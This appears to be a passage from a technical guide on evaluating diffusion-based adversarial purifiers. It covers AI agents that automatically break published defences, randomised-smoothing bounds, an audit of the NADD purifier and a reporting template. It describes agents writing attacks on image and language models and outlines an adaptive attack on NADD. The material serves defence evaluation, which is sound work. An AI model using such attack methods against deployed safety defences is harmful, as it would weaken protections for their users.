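The 2020 study concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but AI agents have since automated part of the work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could break published defences without human help. Their best combination of agents broke 87 percent of exercise-style defences, which have short, clean code, but only 37 percent of real research implementations. Claude Opus 4, the best single model they highlight, broke 79 and 30 percent respectively.

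The benchmark has 51 real implementations and 24 exercises. An agent receives the defence's code, a distance limit and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions within that limit. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images falls below half the clean accuracy. This threshold is lenient because the agent does not have to find the strongest attack.

In the March 2025 version of the study, Carlini and colleagues recorded how far each agent got. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results on the 51 real implementations were as follows:

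| Stage | Defences on which the agent succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Find a useful direction with one FGSM step | 13 |
| Break it with PGD | 11 |

The largest number of failures came before the attack began. Some agents rejected their own correct copies of randomised defences because the outputs did not match exactly. Fixing the random seed, as in a finite-difference check, would solve that problem. One agent replaced a missing gradient with the gradient of the sum of the pixels, which is unrelated to the class. The agents that reached PGD never found the right remedy for defences that obfuscated their gradients.

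These results come from 2025 models, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods, mostly by recombining them. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any defence.

Adding an agent to the evaluation of an image purifier is cheap, as the 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. The evaluator can verify a success by measuring how far the returned images are from the originals and running them through an untouched copy of the defence. If the agent fails, that doesn't show that the defence is robust, as with any other failed attack.

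### When the attacker's computation matters

Limiting the attacker's computation during a test reduces the number of errors found without reducing the number that exist. It also favours slow defences. If two purifiers are equally robust but one takes 100 times as long to run, an attack with a fixed time budget gets a hundredth as many steps against the slow one. The slow purifier then looks more robust until someone finds a faster approximation or uses more hardware.

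Evaluators have limited budgets, so they should report when those limits forced them to stop an attack. AutoAdvExBench sets no limit on running time, computation or failed attempts, but Carlini and colleagues strongly encourage participants to report all three. If accuracy was still falling when the attack stopped, the measured accuracy is a loose upper bound on the defence's true accuracy under attack.

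A threat model can limit an attacker's queries or computation when the system enforces the limit. For example, if an online service allows 1,000 queries per account and keeps its weights secret, robustness against 1,000 queries is a meaningful claim. Evaluators should state the limit in advance and consider attackers who open several accounts or practise on a substitute model. A limit on white-box computation is much harder to justify, because nobody can stop an attacker who has the weights from running the model for longer.

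### How many images to test

For a random sample of n images with accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way. In the ImageNet test by Du and colleagues, 22 of 100 photographs were still classified correctly under attack. The 95 percent interval runs from about 15 to 31 percent, and is slightly lopsided because accuracy can't fall below zero. Their CIFAR-10 result of 42.75 percent is 218 of 510 images, which is uncertain by about 4 points either way. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 9,400 images.

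This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. A better attack might reduce accuracy further, so the interval's lower end is not a lower bound on robustness. For the 42.75 percent result, the interval supports the claim that robust accuracy is probably no higher than about 47 percent.

Comparing two defences takes fewer images if both are tested on the same ones, because an image that is difficult for one defence tends to be difficult for the other. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested the purifier DC-4 on 60 web pages against an attacker who did not know the defence. DC-4 scored 87.5 percent, with an interval of 79.2 to 94.2, and a variant without its attention mask scored 84.2 percent, with an interval of 75.0 to 92.5. The interval for the difference was −1.7 to 9.2 points. It would have been about twice as wide if the two had been tested on separate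 sets of pages.

### Lower bounds from randomised smoothing

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but randomised smoothing can give a lower bound. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A diffusion model can remove the noise from each copy before it is classified.

Suppose the most common label has probability p, which is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an L2 norm below

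R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. With p = 0.8, it is only 0.42. In practice, the evaluator estimates p from thousands of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower estimate, so the certificate has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

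Certified accuracy at a limit ε is the share of test images that the defence labels correctly and for which R is at least ε. If certified accuracy is 50 percent and accuracy under the best attack is 62 percent, the true robust accuracy lies between the two, apart from sampling error. This holds only if both numbers are for the same defence, norm and limit.

Ignoring that condition can produce an apparent contradiction. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) certified 71 percent accuracy on ImageNet with a diffusion denoiser, while Du and colleagues' attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22 percent. But the certificate covers only changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. The attack may change every colour value of a 256 × 256 photograph by 4/255, which gives an L2 norm of about 7. The certificate also applies to a vote over many noisy copies of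 an image, whereas DiffPure normally purifies the image once, and the two systems use different classifiers.

The norms differ less on CIFAR-10, but the conversion still matters. An L∞ change of 8/255 can have an L2 norm of 1.74, so a certificate for an L2 limit of 0.5 guarantees protection only against L∞ changes of up to about 2.3/255.

### An audit of NADD

*NADD*, from January 2026, describes a diffusion purifier that adds much more noise than DiffPure and then pulls the image back towards the input. It reports a record 44.23 percent accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. It is a good test case because its evaluation is better than many earlier ones but leaves several important questions open.

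NADD's denoising chain is short enough to allow full gradients, so the choice of gradient is sound. On CIFAR-10, PGD ran for 200 steps with 20 noise draws. The paper does not report a gradient check, a convergence plot or a test with more draws. It also omits the step size, number of restarts and AutoAttack version, and the code is due to be released only on publication.

The missing AutoAttack version matters because the two attacks give different results. The table compares NADD on CIFAR-10 with the adversarially trained classifier whose lower score is the best in the paper's list, using the smaller of two network sizes.

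| Defence | L∞ limit 8/255, PGD | L∞ limit 8/255, AutoAttack | L2 limit 0.5, PGD | L2 limit 0.5, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | 59.5% | 71.1% | 85.3% | 81.0% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 63.4% | 85.1% | 78.8% |

The paper reports that, under the L∞ limit, NADD beats adversarial training against AutoAttack but not against PGD. When each defence is judged by its lower score, NADD is behind, with 59.5 percent to adversarial training's 63.4 percent. With the larger network, the scores are 60.0 and 66.6 percent. PGD is the stronger attack on NADD under the L∞ limit, but AutoAttack is stronger under the L2 limit, so both attacks are needed. NADD also scored 85.2 percent against BPDA under the L∞ limit, which does not lower the upper bound of 59.5 percent set by PGD.

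The paper doesn't report the share of images that survive both PGD and AutoAttack. Clean accuracy was about 90 percent, so that share could be anywhere from about 40 percent, if the attacks broke entirely different images, to 59.5 percent, if PGD broke every image that AutoAttack did.

The ImageNet record is based only on AutoAttack. The paper lists a 20-step PGD attack in its ImageNet settings but gives no result for it. On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered accuracy by 11.6 points more than AutoAttack did at the L∞ limit. A gap of that size on ImageNet would put NADD at about 33 percent, below the 39.1 percent that the paper lists for the best adversarially trained classifier. The actual gap is unknown, but the PGD result is needed to support the record.

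Sampling error also weakens the record. The accuracy was measured on a fixed set of 512 images, and the reported margin of 0.67 points apparently reflects variation across runs with seven random seeds. These runs do not measure the uncertainty from the choice of images, which is about 4.3 points either way. The lead over the previous best purifier is 2.1 points, and the paper took that purifier's score from an earlier publication.

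The larger omission is an attack designed around NADD's new component. The paper leaves attackers who exploit the noise amplification or the correction to future research. The published formula suggests where to begin. Each corrected denoising step amounts to

next image = (1 − w) · (ordinary denoising step) + w · (input + small random offset).

With the published settings for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, w is above 0.85 at every corrected step. Three such steps leave less than 0.4 percent of the starting noise, reducing its standard deviation from 16 to about 0.05. If the code follows the formula, the image is then mostly the attacker's input again, so most of the protection has to come from the ordinary denoising steps after the correction stops. In the paper's experiments, robust accuracy was close to zero when the correction never stopped, which fits this reading.

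An attacker could therefore skip the early steps, start at the point where the correction stops with the input plus a random offset, and differentiate only the remaining steps. The resulting images would still have to fool the complete purifier. Each corrected step uses the input directly, so an attack on the full system must also include the gradient through each of those uses. Earlier code for guided purifiers left out this kind of path.

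### A reporting template

The example entries describe an invented purifier for CIFAR-10.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | L∞ limit of 8/255 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale; the system purifies each image once |
| Attacker's knowledge | All weights and code, but not the noise drawn at test time |
| Images | 1,000 random test images, counting those misclassified before the attack; clean accuracy 89.2% |
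| Gradient | Exact, with checkpointing; agrees with finite differences on 20 images with fixed seeds |
| Main attack | PGD, 200 steps of 2/255, 5 restarts, 20 draws, cross-entropy and DLR losses |
| Convergence | Doubling steps, restarts or draws changed accuracy on 200 images by at most 0.5 points |
| Accuracy under each attack | PGD 44.1%; latent search with a separate VAE 61.0%; search using outputs only 70.3%; PGD through a shortened purifier 42.8% |
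| Adaptive attack | The shortened purifier, because the last ten steps do most of the denoising; an outside team and an AI agent each had a week to improve on it |
| Combined accuracy | 38.5%, choosing the worst image on 50 purifications and scoring it on 50 fresh ones |
| Sampling error | 95% interval 35.5% to 41.5%; a better attack could lower the result further |
| Masking tests | Accuracy at 16/255, 32/255 and 128/255; planted examples found on 97% of 100 images |
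| True class | Raters confirmed the original class for 198 of 200 sampled successes |
| Lower bound | None for this system and limit |
| Computation | 900 hours on one named graphics card; nothing stopped early to save cost |
| Released files | Code, weights, seeds, image list and every final attacked image |
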